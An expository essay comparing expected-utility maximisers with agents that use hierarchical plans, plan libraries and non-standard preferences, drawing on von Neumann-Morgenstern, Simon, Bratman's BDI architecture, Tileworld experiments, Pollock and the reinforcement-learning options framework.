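# Agents with hierarchical plans and non-utility preferences, compared with expected-utility maximisers

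## What an expected-utility maximiser is, and what is being compared with it

Decision theory studies how agents choose, or ought to choose, when they cannot be sure what their actions will bring about. An agent is anything that picks among options, such as a person, a firm, a robot or a piece of software. Economists, statisticians and many AI researchers model the ideal agent as an expected-utility maximiser. It assigns a number, called a utility, to every possible outcome, and always picks the option with the highest probability-weighted average utility.

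People don't seem to choose like that, and neither do many machines. They act from habit, from partly formed plans, and from several concerns at once that they may have no way of adding up. Someone who wants to predict such an agent, or to build a safe one, needs to know how much this difference matters. It might matter very little if the agent ends up doing what a maximiser would have done.

### Expected utility

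In symbols, the expected utility of an act A is

EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) × U(o),

where the sum runs over all outcomes o, P_A(o) is the probability of outcome o if the agent does A, and U(o) is the utility of that outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* works this through for someone who is about to take a long walk and wonders whether to carry an umbrella. The chance of rain is 0.6. Staying dry with an umbrella to lug around has utility 5, getting wet has utility 0, and staying dry with free hands has utility 10. Taking the umbrella yields 5 whatever the weather. Leaving it at home yields 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. A maximiser takes the umbrella.

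If the utilities are instead 4, 2 and 8, the walker still likes free hands best and a soaking least, but leaving the umbrella now comes to 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, more than the 4 for taking it. So a utility function has to represent the relative sizes of the gaps between outcomes as well as their ranking. Its zero point and unit are arbitrary, as with temperature scales.

Gambles are the usual way to measure how much more an agent prefers one option to another. *Decision Theory* (2015), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a traveller who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. We offer her a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and adjust the odds until she is indifferent between the lottery and a sure trip to Bangkok. If she is indifferent when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, then on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1, Bangkok is 0.75.

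### The four axioms and what they prove

This way of measuring assumes that the traveller weighs lotteries by their expected utility. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern replaced that assumption with four conditions (axioms) on her preferences. For them, a lottery is any option that yields prizes with known probabilities, and the prizes can be lotteries too.

- *Completeness*: of any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. An official breaches this if she cannot rank teaching two more people to read against helping two more people reach sixty, and does not regard them as equally good either.
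- *Transitivity*: if the agent likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, then it likes C at least as much as A. A car buyer who compares A with B on speed, B with C on safety, and C with A on looks may prefer B to A, C to B, and A to C.
- *Continuity*: if B falls between A and C in the agent's preferences, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B. A person who would turn down every gamble between death and a ten-dollar gain, however small the chance of death, breaches it.
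- *Independence*: if the agent likes B at least as much as A, then replacing A with B inside a larger lottery never makes that lottery worse. People breach this when they pay extra for certainty in one choice and then won't pay for the same improvement in the odds once certainty is out of reach.

Few people violate the continuity axiom consistently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people who say they would never risk their lives for ten dollars would presumably cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill.

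The violation of independence is more robust. The economist Maurice Allais described it in the 1950s, and one version uses a hundred tickets, one of which is drawn. In the first choice, the agent can have $2,400 for sure, or a gamble that pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on one. Many people take the sure money. In the second choice, the agent can have a gamble that pays $2,400 on 34 tickets or one that pays $2,500 on 33, and each pays nothing otherwise. Many of the same people now choose the $2,500 gamble. No utility function yields both answers, because taking the sure money requires 0.34 × U($2,400) to exceed 0.33 × U($2,500) + 0.01 × U($0), and choosing the $2,500 gamble requires the reverse. Yet people who choose this way can explain that ending up with nothing feels worse when they could have had $2,400 for certain.

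In their representation theorem, von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy all four axioms if and only if some utility function exists whose expected value ranks the lotteries as the agent does. That function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit. The proof uses the Bangkok trick again. Continuity guarantees that every outcome is exactly as good as some lottery between the best outcome and the worst. Independence lets us replace the outcome with that lottery inside any bigger gamble. Every gamble is therefore equivalent to some chance of getting the best outcome rather than the worst. That chance is the gamble's expected utility when the worst outcome has utility 0 and the best has utility 1, and the agent prefers whichever gamble has the larger chance.

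The theorem covers only lotteries whose probabilities are known, so choices that depend on the weather or the stock market need a stronger result. The statistician Leonard Savage proved one in 1954, which derives both the agent's probabilities and its utilities from its preferences. The theorem also doesn't establish that rational agents must obey the axioms. Philosophers still dispute that, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists goods that resist comparison among the four main challenges to expected utility. Nothing in the theorem restricts what an agent values, so a miser and a saint can both satisfy all four axioms.

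### Having a utility function and acting as if one had it

The theorem describes an agent's choices, but it is most often over-read as a claim about how the agent makes them. Suppose a second walker has never thought about utilities and follows her mother's rule of taking the umbrella when the forecast chance of rain is above one half. A maximiser does the same if its utilities are 5 for taking the umbrella, 0 for leaving it and getting rain, and 10 for leaving it and staying dry. When the chance of rain is p, leaving the umbrella is worth 10 × (1 − p), which drops below 5 exactly when p passes one half. The utility function therefore reproduces the walker's choices perfectly, although she doesn't use it to make them. A utility function used in this way is called an *as-if representation*.

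The inference from "a utility function represents her choices" to "she has that utility function" needs a further premise, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the Reality Condition. This premise is questionable because anyone we can describe as maximising expected utility with degrees of belief that obey the probability axioms, we can also describe as *failing* to maximise it with degrees of belief that violate them. The choices alone do not favour either description. In *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, Meacham and Weisberg go further and argue that the theorems can neither establish what utilities and degrees of belief are nor justify the rule of maximising expected utility.

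Whether an agent's preferences are complete also depends on what counts as a preference. Many economists have identified preference with choice, which makes completeness automatic, because an agent that has to act always ends up choosing something. Most philosophers treat a preference as a judgement that explains the choice. In their sense, an agent can accept one of two job offers while having no view on which is better, and an observer who sees only the choice can't tell whether the agent has such a view.

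Herbert Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), found a "complete lack of evidence" that people do, or could, calculate expected utilities in any choice of real complexity. He allowed that the unconscious might be better at it than the conscious mind, but he estimated that in the middle of a chess game, eight moves by each side allow about 10²⁴ legal continuations. In two positions he tried, he needed to examine fewer than a hundred with a cruder method of search.

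### Choosing over time: Markov decision processes

An umbrella is a single choice. For choices that follow one another, the usual model is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each step. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend on the current state and action alone, however the agent got there. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every state the agent may be in. Solving an MDP usually means finding the policy with the highest expected value of

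r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …,

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. An agent that follows this policy is an expected-utility maximiser whose outcomes are whole runs of events and whose utility is the discounted total of reward.

### The other kind of agent

The forum post *Hierarchical planning* starts with the example of a shopper who needs groceries. In its account, an ideal planner would need a policy for every eventuality, including the peanut butter being on the second shelf instead of the third. It would also need each step in full detail, down to which muscle to contract and how hard.

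The shopper settles on something like "bike to the supermarket, get vegetables and tofu, come home". The shopper expands "bike to the supermarket" into "put on shoes and a coat, fetch the bike" only when it is time to leave, and turns "put on shoes" into movements only after that. If the bike light dies on the way, the shopper adds "buy batteries" to the plan. This is a *hierarchical plan*, whose steps are subtasks that the agent fills in later. The shopper has made the trip many times, and probably recalls much of the plan from a stored recipe instead of working it out. A collection of such recipes is a *plan library*.

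The details the shopper fills in later also reflect some of their values. The plan "get some groceries" does not rule out robbing the neighbour, but the shopper never considers it, because all the more concrete plans they know for getting groceries involve going to a shop. Someone who looked for the shopper's goals only at the top level of the plan would miss this.

The shopper may also want several things from the trip, such as food that is cheap, tastes good and did not involve cruelty to animals. A maximiser has an exchange rate between these aims, but the shopper may not. Simon gave the example of a person comparing two jobs on salary, climate, pleasantness of work and prestige, which may have no "common denominator". Other people rank their concerns in strict order, or stop at the first option that is good enough, which Simon called *satisficing*.

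The shopper therefore departs from the ideal in both plan structure and preference structure. *Plan structure* is how an agent computes its choices, whether by working out a full policy in advance, filling in a sketch on the way, or following a recipe from memory. *Preference structure* is what the agent values and how those values combine. The distinction is useful because an agent can depart from the ideal in one but not the other.

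The robot in Poole's *A Framework for Decision-Theoretic Planning I* (1996) maximises expected utility without a policy covering every state. It chooses among conditional plans, which are sequences of steps with branches that depend on what its sensors report. It has to get into a laboratory whose door may be locked, with a key that may be in one of several places and a staircase it may fall down. Getting in adds 1,000 to its utility, crashing subtracts 1,000, and whatever remains of an initial 200 units of resources is added. Poole objects to equating decision theory with making policies, and the robot shows why, because its plan structure is unlike an MDP solver's but its preferences are orthodox. The direct route to the door uses 50 units and risks the stairs, while the safe route uses 70. If the robot would otherwise get in, the safe route has the higher expected utility once the chance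 of a fall on the direct route exceeds about 1 per cent.

A second robot in the same building has the reverse combination. It models every state and computes a complete policy, but it ranks avoiding a fall above everything else, so the laboratory and resources matter only when it chooses between plans with equal chances of a fall. It will take the long way round to avoid a one-in-a-billion risk. More computation would not change this, because the robot's preferences themselves violate the continuity axiom. If both robots took the detour on a day when the stairs were slippery, an observer could not tell them apart from that behaviour alone.

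### When a model of an agent is useful

So we learn little about an agent from the fact that *some* utility function matches its behaviour. A useful model of an agent should fit the choices observed so far, be shorter than a plain list of those choices, and predict choices in situations not yet observed.

Fit is the weakest of these, because the same data can fit the maximiser and its rivals equally well. Simon returned to this point in his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978). Economists had long cited, as support for utility maximisation, the fact that people generally buy less of a good when its price rises. But Gary Becker, who supported the theory, had shown that many other decision rules, including some quite irrational ones, produce the same pattern, because a price rise changes what people can afford.

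A utility function over whole histories of the world can be written to match any behaviour, but it may be as long as the record it was meant to explain. Requiring a model to be brief as well as to fit the behaviour rules out this trivial kind of fit. Still, brevity can mislead. Simon noted that "people maximise utility" is quick to state but assumes a great deal about human powers of calculation, so Occam's razor can count against it as well as for it. Nor does the shortest model always identify what an agent wants. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites a result that favouring simple models cannot by itself rule out the absurd hypothesis that people are trying to *frustrate* their own preferences.

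The main test left is therefore how well the model predicts choices in new situations. Suppose we have watched the walker with her mother's rule for thirty mornings. The utilities 5, 0 and 10 fit every choice and are much shorter than a list of the choices. Then she gets a featherweight umbrella, and the utility of staying dry while carrying it rises from 5 to 8. A maximiser would now take it whenever the chance of rain exceeds 20 per cent. She still leaves it at home until the forecast passes 50 per cent, because her rule ignores the umbrella's weight. The model predicts her choices well only while the things her rule ignores stay the same.

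How accurate predictions need to be depends on what they are for. The economist Milton Friedman wanted to judge a theory by whether its predictions are good enough for their purpose, which economists often took to be forecasting markets. Simon replied that individual decisions can be observed directly, second by second if necessary, and that a theory that gets them wrong is wrong about something. Friedman's standard may be enough for a market analyst, but it seems much less adequate for someone who has to predict one particular agent, perhaps in circumstances that agent has never encountered.

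### From Simon to agent foundations

Simon came to the subject in the mid-1930s, when he studied how Milwaukee's school board and public works department jointly ran the city's recreation facilities. The two agency heads seemed to agree on the programme's aims but constantly quarrelled over how to split money between maintenance and play supervision. Simon's economics books suggested that they should shift money until the last dollar did equal good in both uses. They couldn't, because nobody could measure how much good a dollar did in either. Instead, each judged by a subgoal he could see. One wanted a green oasis, and the other wanted a place where children played together. Simon spent much of his career on theories of how to decide, and by 1978 he was conceding that most of economics had focused on what to decide.

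The philosopher Michael Bratman, in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), treated intentions as commitments that shape later deliberation. For example, a person who has decided to go to the supermarket stops weighing whether to go and starts thinking about how to get there. AI researchers turned this idea into the belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent, which selects goals from its desires, commits to plans for achieving them and acts on those plans.

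The question has since come back in agent foundations, the part of AI safety research that studies in the abstract what agents are and how they reason. Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems act on human values, have traditionally assumed that sufficiently advanced systems will maximise expected utility even though people do not. Critics have disputed this assumption since at least 2018, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that maximising is neither necessary nor sufficient for rational agency. Writers in one of these literatures do not always know the others. When a reader of *Hierarchical planning* brought up Bratman, the post's author had read none of his work and worried that he might get bogged down in what human planning "really is" instead of asking which models of it are useful.

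## Agents that act from a library of plans

Bratman's theory of intention appealed to AI researchers because it addressed the practical problem that the world can change while an agent is still deciding what to do. *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) allows that an agent with unlimited computing power might calculate at every instant which course of action has the highest expected utility. A real agent needs time for the calculation, and the longer it takes, the more likely its assumptions are to be out of date by the end. Planning programs had mostly avoided the problem by assuming that nothing would change before the plan was ready.

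In the 1988 design, the plans an agent has adopted limit what it considers next. For example, someone who has decided to go to a meeting ignores options that would keep her away and makes her other plans on the assumption that she will attend.

### The BDI cycle

Bratman and colleagues illustrate their design with Rosie, an imaginary robot that repairs computer equipment. If someone reports a terminal with a faulty display, one turn of the cycle runs roughly as follows.

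1. *Update beliefs.* Rosie adds the report to what it already believes, including that picture tubes often burn out.
2. *Generate options.* A means-end reasoner looks at the plans Rosie has adopted but not finished, and proposes ways to complete them. An opportunity analyser proposes options in response to changes in the surroundings, whether or not they serve an existing plan.
3. *Filter.* A compatibility filter discards options that Rosie could not carry out alongside its current intentions, such as a second repair across town at the same hour.
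4. *Commit.* Rosie weighs the surviving options against each other, and the winner becomes an intention. Here the intention is to fix the display.
5. *Select a recipe.* The plan library says which actions achieve which effects under which conditions. Rosie picks "replace the tube".
6. *Act.* Rosie takes a new tube to the terminal.
7. *Decide whether to reconsider.* On arrival Rosie learns more about the fault, and either carries on or reopens the question.

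Other descriptions divide the work differently. In *On Approximating the Best Decision for an Autonomous Agent*, Simari and Parsons use "filter" for the whole process of choosing intentions, and they treat BDI as a family of models.

The design doesn't specify how the weighing in step 4 works. Cariani, in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, assumes that it is some kind of expected-value calculation, and nothing in the cycle rules that out. Rosie's preferences may therefore be entirely standard. Rosie differs from an expected-utility maximiser in that it maximises over a short list of options, which its earlier commitments helped to narrow.

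The Procedural Reasoning System (PRS), which Michael Georgeff and Amy Lansky described in 1987, acts from a library of plans. The philosopher John Pollock, in *Planning Agents*, calls it the first implemented BDI architecture. Each procedure in its library pairs a list of steps with a condition for when to use them. When a goal or a new belief meets the condition, PRS can adopt the procedure without working out each time why the steps should succeed. It also begins to act on plans before it has filled in all their details.

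A stored plan works only under certain conditions, and nobody can list them all. Pollock gives the example of feeding a cat. Opening a can, emptying it into a bowl and putting the bowl in front of the cat usually works, but not if the cat is chasing a mouse, comatose or frightened of the dishwasher, and there are endless other exceptions. Side effects are also impossible to list in full. A meal makes the cat slightly heavier, which matters only if the cat is sitting on a board that is about to give way. People deal with such cases by reasoning about the situation they are in, whereas an agent that only looks up plans is limited to the cases the plans' author foresaw.

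Plans in this design are deliberately incomplete, partly because an agent can't foresee the details and partly because details can conflict with other plans. Someone who intends to spend all her cash at lunch can still intend to buy a book afterwards, as long as she hasn't already decided to pay for it in cash. Leaving the method of payment open rules out fewer options, but she has to choose a method eventually or the plan will fail.

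### The filter and its override

A filter is worth having only if it takes much less computation than the deliberation it prevents. Bratman and colleagues suggest simply checking whether two actions overlap in time or place. This check will sometimes be "leaky", letting through options that clash, or "clogged", blocking compatible ones.

Some options deserve attention even though they conflict with an existing plan. The design includes a *filter override*, a set of conditions under which the agent considers such an option anyway. If an option meets one of these conditions, the agent weighs it against the intention it conflicts with, and may still keep the intention. Bratman and colleagues call the agent *cautious* when a conflicting option triggers the override, and *bold* when it doesn't and the agent carries on with its plan. They work through six situations that could arise when Rosie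 brings the new tube to the terminal.

| What Rosie finds | Rosie is | What deliberation favours | Does this pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone has turned the contrast down | Cautious | Turning it up | Yes, it is far cheaper than a new tube |
| The old tube is repairable | Cautious | Repair, by a small margin | No, deliberating costs more than it gains |
| The old tube is repairable but will soon fail again | Cautious | Replacement, as planned | No, the plan stays the same |
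| A spare tube, worse than Rosie's | Bold | Rosie's own tube | Yes |
| A spare tube, slightly better and easy to compare | Bold | The spare | No |
| A spare tube, slightly better, but comparing would displace important work | Bold | The spare | Yes |

In the last case, Rosie installs a tube that is worse than one it knows about. Bratman and colleagues don't count this as a fault, because deliberating and then switching would together have been worse than going ahead.

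No override gets every case right. If one triggered only when deliberation would lead to a worthwhile change, the agent could switch without deliberating. In practice, a designer has to accept either more wasted deliberation or more missed improvements. If tubes are expensive, Rosie should probably reconsider whenever a cheaper repair turns up. It should stick with the tube it brought if one tube is much like another.

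Suppose a busy agent receives ten offers an hour, all incompatible with what it is doing. It loses 1 point for each offer it evaluates, and one offer in ten would gain it 4 points. Evaluating all ten would therefore leave it 6 points worse off each hour. It can avoid that loss by filtering out every offer, but it then misses one that it would take if it could evaluate offers without losing points.

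An override can do better than either policy if an easy-to-check cue helps pick out the good offer. Suppose checking the cue takes no effort, the override lets through m offers an hour, and the good one is among them with probability q. The agent then gains 4q − m an hour. If the override lets through two offers an hour, the agent gains 2 an hour when the good one is always among them, and nothing when it is among them only half the time.

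Expected utility could still be used to design the agent. A maximiser that counted its own computation as a loss of utility would compare −6, 0 and 2, and would choose the good override. The two agents behave differently when circumstances change. Suppose that no easily checked cue is available, so both agents start by filtering out every offer, and that in a quiet hour the utility lost by evaluating an offer falls to 0.1. Evaluating all ten now yields 4 − 1 = 3, so a maximiser that redid the calculation would start looking at every offer, while an agent with a fixed filter would go on ignoring them. Bratman and colleagues suggest that an agent might eventually adjust its own override when it notices too much fruitless deliberation or too many missed opportunities. This would bring its behaviour closer to the maximiser's, but only after it had made some of those mistakes.

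### How its behaviour differs from a maximiser's

The most obvious difference is persistence. The optimal action in an MDP depends on the current state, regardless of how the agent got there. A BDI agent's action also depends on what it has already decided. Suppose two copies of Rosie are in front of the same terminal with the same beliefs, desires and tubes, but only the first has decided to install the tube it brought. If both then see a slightly better spare, the first may ignore it, while the second compares the tubes and takes the spare. An observer can restore the MDP description by counting the intention as part of the state, but then has to find out what the intention is.

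Persistence is weak evidence of commitment, because a maximiser also tends to finish what it has started. Once it is halfway to a goal, finishing takes less effort than starting again on another. A better test is to offer the agent an alternative that is worth switching to even after counting the progress already made, but that falls below the override's threshold. A maximiser that can deliberate without using time or resources will switch, while the BDI agent will keep to its plan.

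A BDI agent also tends to miss opportunities that clash with its current plans. It may decline a clashing offer that would gain it 4 and then accept a compatible one that gains it 2, so anyone who inferred its values from those two choices would rank the offers in the wrong order. If the clashing offer gradually improves, the agent keeps declining it until the improvement triggers the override, and then may suddenly change course.

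The agent doesn't consider options outside its library, however high their payoff. If Rosie had no recipe for adjusting the contrast, it would replace a working tube every time someone turned the contrast down. Making tubes ten times as expensive wouldn't change this, and giving Rosie longer to think would help only if it could also build new plans from scratch.

The expected-utility model should predict such an agent fairly well when the library covers the useful options and few of them conflict with what the agent is already doing. In other cases, how much commitment helps or hurts is an empirical question, at least for artificial agents.

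### Experiments in Tileworld

In 1990, Martha Pollack, one of the designers of the 1988 architecture, and Marc Ringuette introduced a testbed called Tileworld. An agent moves around a grid, avoids obstacles and scores points by pushing tiles into holes. Holes appear and disappear as it works, so it may have to choose between the hole it is heading for and a new one. The task is a simplified version of a robot delivering messages around an office.

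David Kinny and Michael Georgeff, in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (1991), used a simpler version in which the agent scores by reaching a hole. They varied how often the agent reconsidered. A cautious agent reconsidered at every tick of the clock, a bold agent only after completing its current plan, and a third agent after a fixed number of ticks. As Cariani summarises the results, bold agents (which Cariani would rather call "stubborn") did better when the world changed slowly, because they wasted no time reopening settled questions, and cautious agents did best when it changed very fast. Performance also depended on how much information the agents had and how reliably their actions worked.

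Pollack, in *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, repeated the comparison in a more complex world. Her agent had more to deliberate about because it also had to keep itself fuelled and build stockpiles of tiles, and it scored more for filling a hole with tiles of the matching shape. She tested 14 degrees of commitment at 11 rates of change in the world, running 51 trials of 80,000 clock ticks for each combination.

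More committed agents generally scored higher. Pollack called the gap between the most and least committed "not enormous", but it was statistically significant at every rate of change except the slowest and the fastest. The gap grew as the world sped up, then shrank. Pollack's explanation is that in a slow world few new options turn up and there is usually time to think about them. As the world speeds up, time spent deliberating matters more and filtering helps more. In a very fast world the agent completes only a small share of its possible tasks, so each missed opportunity does more harm.

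Both studies found that commitment can help, but their results differ somewhat for worlds that change quickly. In Pollack's data, the advantage of commitment shrinks but never becomes a disadvantage, whereas Kinny and Georgeff's cautious agents did better than the more committed ones. This is possibly because Kinny and Georgeff's agents reconsidered at fixed intervals, while Pollack's used a filter that could respond to what had changed. The worlds differed in other ways too, so this is only a guess.

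Both experiments compare BDI agents with each other, so they can't tell us how far any of them falls short of the best possible performance. Simari and Parsons set out to measure that by solving the simplified Tileworld as an MDP. On a grid of n by n squares, the agent can be in any of n² places and each square may or may not contain a hole. The number of states is therefore

n² × 2^(n²).

A grid with n = 3 has 4,608 states, one with n = 4 has 1,048,576, and one with n = 5 has 838,860,800. Simari and Parsons put the limit of direct calculation at about n = 4 or 5. A grid with n = 20 would have roughly 10¹²³ states.

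They couldn't compute the optimum for interesting sizes, so they approximated it. Some of their MDP agents considered only the one, two or three nearest holes. Another used a 7 by 7 window made of four overlapping 4 by 4 grids, each small enough to solve exactly. They compared these agents with an existing BDI agent, running each model 20 times at each rate of change.

On a 7 by 7 grid, the best MDP approximation, which tracked the three nearest holes, reached a larger share of the holes than the BDI agent did, even when replanning took the BDI agent no time. On a 20 by 20 grid, the BDI agent did much better when holes changed slowly, and it never did worse than the MDP approximation. The gap nearly closed at the fastest rates of change, when holes vanished before either agent could reach them.

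The larger experiment is weaker evidence against expected-utility maximisation than it may sound, because the agents differed in how much they could see as well as in how they planned. The BDI agent could see the whole 20 by 20 grid and made a complete plan, but only for reaching one hole at a time. The agent with the window had an exact solution for each small grid but could see only three squares in any direction. Simari and Parsons describe their approximations as "somewhat crude" and their conclusions as tentative, and a better MDP solver would presumably keep its lead on larger grids. But the number of states grows so fast that any solver that has to consider every state will fail on a large enough grid.

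### John Pollock's argument against optimality

Simari and Parsons assume that a best policy exists but that agents cannot attain it. John Pollock argues in *Against Optimality* that an agent in the open world usually has no best plan to approximate.

He first argues for judging plans instead of single actions. Suppose an agent has to move a ton of gold and a ton of silver with a truck built to carry one ton. Each delivery is worth 10, each trip costs 1, and carrying both loads at once does an expected 5 of damage to the springs. Taking only the gold or only the silver yields 9, while taking both yields 20 − 1 − 5 = 14. An agent that compared these three actions would overload the truck, although making two trips would yield 18. So it has to assess the two trips together, as a plan.

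Pollock objects to the rule that an agent should adopt a plan only if no competing plan has a higher expected value, because plans can differ in *scope*, which is how much of the agent's future they cover. Suppose an office robot has to deliver a document to either of two offices, and delivering to the first is worth 10 and to the second 9. If recharging the battery is worth 5, "deliver to the second office, then recharge" is worth 14, so it beats delivering to the first. "Deliver to the first office, then recharge" is worth 15, but it loses to a plan that goes to the second office, recharges and does one more useful errand. Almost any plan has a competitor that beats it simply by including more, so the rule would prevent the robot from adopting a plan.

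Refusing to count plans that join unrelated goals might stop this, but it would also exclude the two-trip plan. Pollock points out that delivering the gold and delivering the silver are unrelated goals too.

Another possible solution is to compare only *universal plans*, which specify what to do in every situation for the rest of the agent's existence. The comparison is fair because nobody can extend a universal plan. An MDP policy for the whole world would be such a plan. Pollock objects that no real agent could find one. An agent that distinguished only 300 yes-or-no features of its surroundings would have to plan for 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, situations. If the agent solves a smaller MDP instead, the original problem returns, because the best policy for a larger problem need not contain the best policy for the smaller one.

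Pollock also gives an example in which people easily find the best plan without considering every state. A table holds 300 blocks, each with a button that makes a robot arm try to remove it. Removing a block earns $100, and each push costs $2. Half the blocks are greasy, and the arm lifts a greasy block only one time in ten. The agent has 300 chances to push a button and can pay $1 to look at the table between pushes. Everyone Pollock asked quickly saw that the best plan is to push each button once and never look. Any block still on the table after a push must be greasy, so an untried block is always the better choice. Modelled as an MDP with hidden information, the problem has more than 10⁷⁴⁴ reachable states of knowledge.

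The best reply to the argument about scope is to compare like with like.

The robot's ranking reversed only because recharging was added to one delivery and not to the other. If we fix the list of errands and plan each delivery to make the best use of them, the first office scores 15 and the other 14. A maximiser can do this with the options it has thought of, and any finite list has a best plan. When a new errand comes up, the ranking usually stays the same, because the errand adds about as much to both plans.

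The reply defends expected utility only as a way of ranking the plans an agent has in view. It doesn't show that the top-ranked plan is the best there is. Suppose the robot now learns of a charging point beside the second office. Adding it to the list may reverse the ranking, and expected utility doesn't determine how long the robot should keep looking for such additions.

Pollock's own proposal is closer to this than his title suggests. He merges all the plans that an agent has adopted and not yet carried out into one *master plan*, M. The value of a new local plan P is the difference it makes:

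MEV(P, M) = EV(M + P) − EV(M),

where EV is expected value and MEV is marginal expected value. Sometimes the agent has to drop one plan to add another, as when a robot truck that already plans to refuel finds a cheaper station. Pollock therefore applies the test to changes of any kind, and the agent should make a change if it raises the expected value of the master plan. It never reaches a point where it has found the best plan and can stop. This differs from Simon's satisficing, because an agent that has found a good enough plan still replaces it when a better one turns up.

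Pollock thus still measures improvement by expected value and gives up only the search for a maximum. According to a review of his book *Thinking about Acting* (2006), he asks how one could optimally design agents with limited memory and calculating power. On that reading, optimality applies to the agent's design rather than to each of its choices, much as it did with the filter. To predict what such an agent will do, one needs to know its values, its current master plan and which changes it has considered.

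### When to reconsider an intention

An agent can use Pollock's test to judge whether a proposed change is an improvement, but applying it to every possible change would require the computation that the filter was meant to avoid. The agent still needs a quick way to decide which changes to examine.

Pollack and Ringuette's Tileworld agent used points. It reconsidered when a new hole was worth more than its current target by over some threshold v. Once it was deliberating, it could use a fuller estimate of a hole's value,

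score ÷ (distance from agent to hole + 2 × distance from hole to each tile needed).

Suppose v is 3 and the agent is heading for a 5-point hole that is 4 squares away and needs one tile, which lies 3 squares from the hole. The estimate is 5 ÷ (4 + 6) = 0.5. A 9-point hole appears 20 squares away, with its tile 10 squares from the hole. The extra 4 points trigger the override, but the estimate is only 9 ÷ (20 + 20) = 0.225, so deliberating doesn't change the agent's target. Then a 6-point hole appears 1 square away, with its tile 1 square from the hole. Its estimate is 6 ÷ (1 + 2) = 2, four times that of the current target, but the agent ignores it because it offers only 1 extra point.

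Under a later rule from Martijn Schut and colleagues, the agent roughly estimates what deliberation might offer by dividing its average distance from all squares by the estimated number of new holes since it last deliberated. It reconsiders when the result is less than its distance to the intended hole. Cariani objects that this rule ignores what the new holes are worth and how close they are. Comparing the overall desirability of the old and new options would be more accurate, but would take almost as much computation as deliberating.

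Cariani's own proposal, written for a *Philosophical Studies* issue on normative theory and AI, is to compare the separate factors that make an option desirable, using only those that the agent knows at little or no cost. He calls these *known determinants*. An incompatible option triggers reconsideration if, for at least one such factor i,

dᵢ(new option) − dᵢ(current intention) > τᵢ,

where dᵢ measures how well an option does on that factor and τᵢ is the factor's own threshold. The two options must also answer the same question, such as which hole to fill next. If the agent has not yet settled that question, the new option waits for ordinary deliberation.

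Pollack and Ringuette's rule is the special case where points are the only factor. Adding distance to the hole, with a threshold of 2 squares, fixes the mistake in the example. The 6-point hole is 3 squares closer than the current target, so the agent stops to consider it.

The rule can still miss options that are moderately better in several ways. Suppose an 8-point hole appears 2 squares away, with its tile 3 squares from it. The hole is worth 3 points more than the current target and is 2 squares closer, but neither improvement exceeds its threshold. Yet its estimate is 8 ÷ (2 + 6) = 1, twice that of the current target. With lower thresholds, the agent would deliberate about this hole, but also about more options like the distant 9-point hole. Cariani has not tested the proposal in simulations, and he thinks comparing it with its rivals is urgent.

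## Plans broken into subtasks

The recipes in a plan library can have steps that are tasks with their own recipes, as in the shopper's plan for getting groceries. Splitting a problem like this saves work, because the agent can solve each subtask separately. But the split can also make the agent do worse, even if it solves every subtask perfectly.

Suppose a robot in a room has to reach a goal outside, and it loses 1 point for each step. Door A is 2 steps away, with the goal 9 steps beyond it. Door B is 4 steps away, with the goal 3 steps beyond it. Climbing through the window instead would take 5 steps in total. An expected-utility maximiser that knew all this would take the window. But the robot's designer has split the job into "leave the room" and "walk to the goal", and neither subtask permits climbing.

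### Skills as options

In reinforcement learning, where agents learn from rewards, one way to represent a multi-step skill is an *option*. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, define an option by three parts:

- an initiation set, the states in which the agent can start it;
- a policy, which picks the actions while it runs;
- a termination condition, which gives the probability of stopping in each state.

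An option for opening a door can start wherever there is a door. Its policy is to reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it, and the option ends when the door is open. An ordinary action counts as an option that lasts one step.

A planner can treat options much like actions, as long as it can predict where each one will end and how much reward it will bring on the way. The value of starting option o in state s is

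Q(s, o) = E[r + γᵏ × V(s′)],

where r is the discounted reward collected while the option runs, k is the number of steps it takes, s′ is the state in which it stops, and V(s′) is the value of carrying on from there with the best options available. In the example, each step has a reward of −1 and there is no discounting, so γ is 1. If the robot has the options "go through door A", "go through door B" and "walk to the goal", the first is worth −2 − 9 = −11 and the second −4 − 3 = −7. It uses door B and arrives in 7 steps.

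Adding options doesn't worsen the best achievable result if every ordinary action stays available, because the robot can still ignore its options and find the 5-step route. If the options *replace* the ordinary actions, the shortest route it can build from them takes 7 steps.

Sutton and colleagues illustrated both cases on a grid of four rooms joined by hallways. They gave the agent eight options, each leading from anywhere in a room to one of its two hallways. When the goal was in a hallway, planning with these options alone produced a complete, optimal policy after two rounds of calculation. In the same two rounds, planning with single steps reached only the squares nearest the goal. When the goal was in the middle of a room, the hallway options alone could never fully solve the problem, because none of them ended there. An agent that learned with only those options reached the goal by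 chance while walking between hallways. Planning with options and single steps together worked well in both cases, although extra options can slow planning down.

An agent that finishes every option it starts can waste steps too. In another of their examples, an agent crosses an open space using seven options, each heading straight for a landmark. Going from landmark to landmark takes 600 steps. If the agent instead switches at any step where another option has a higher value, it cuts the corners and takes 474 steps, compared with 425 for the best possible route.

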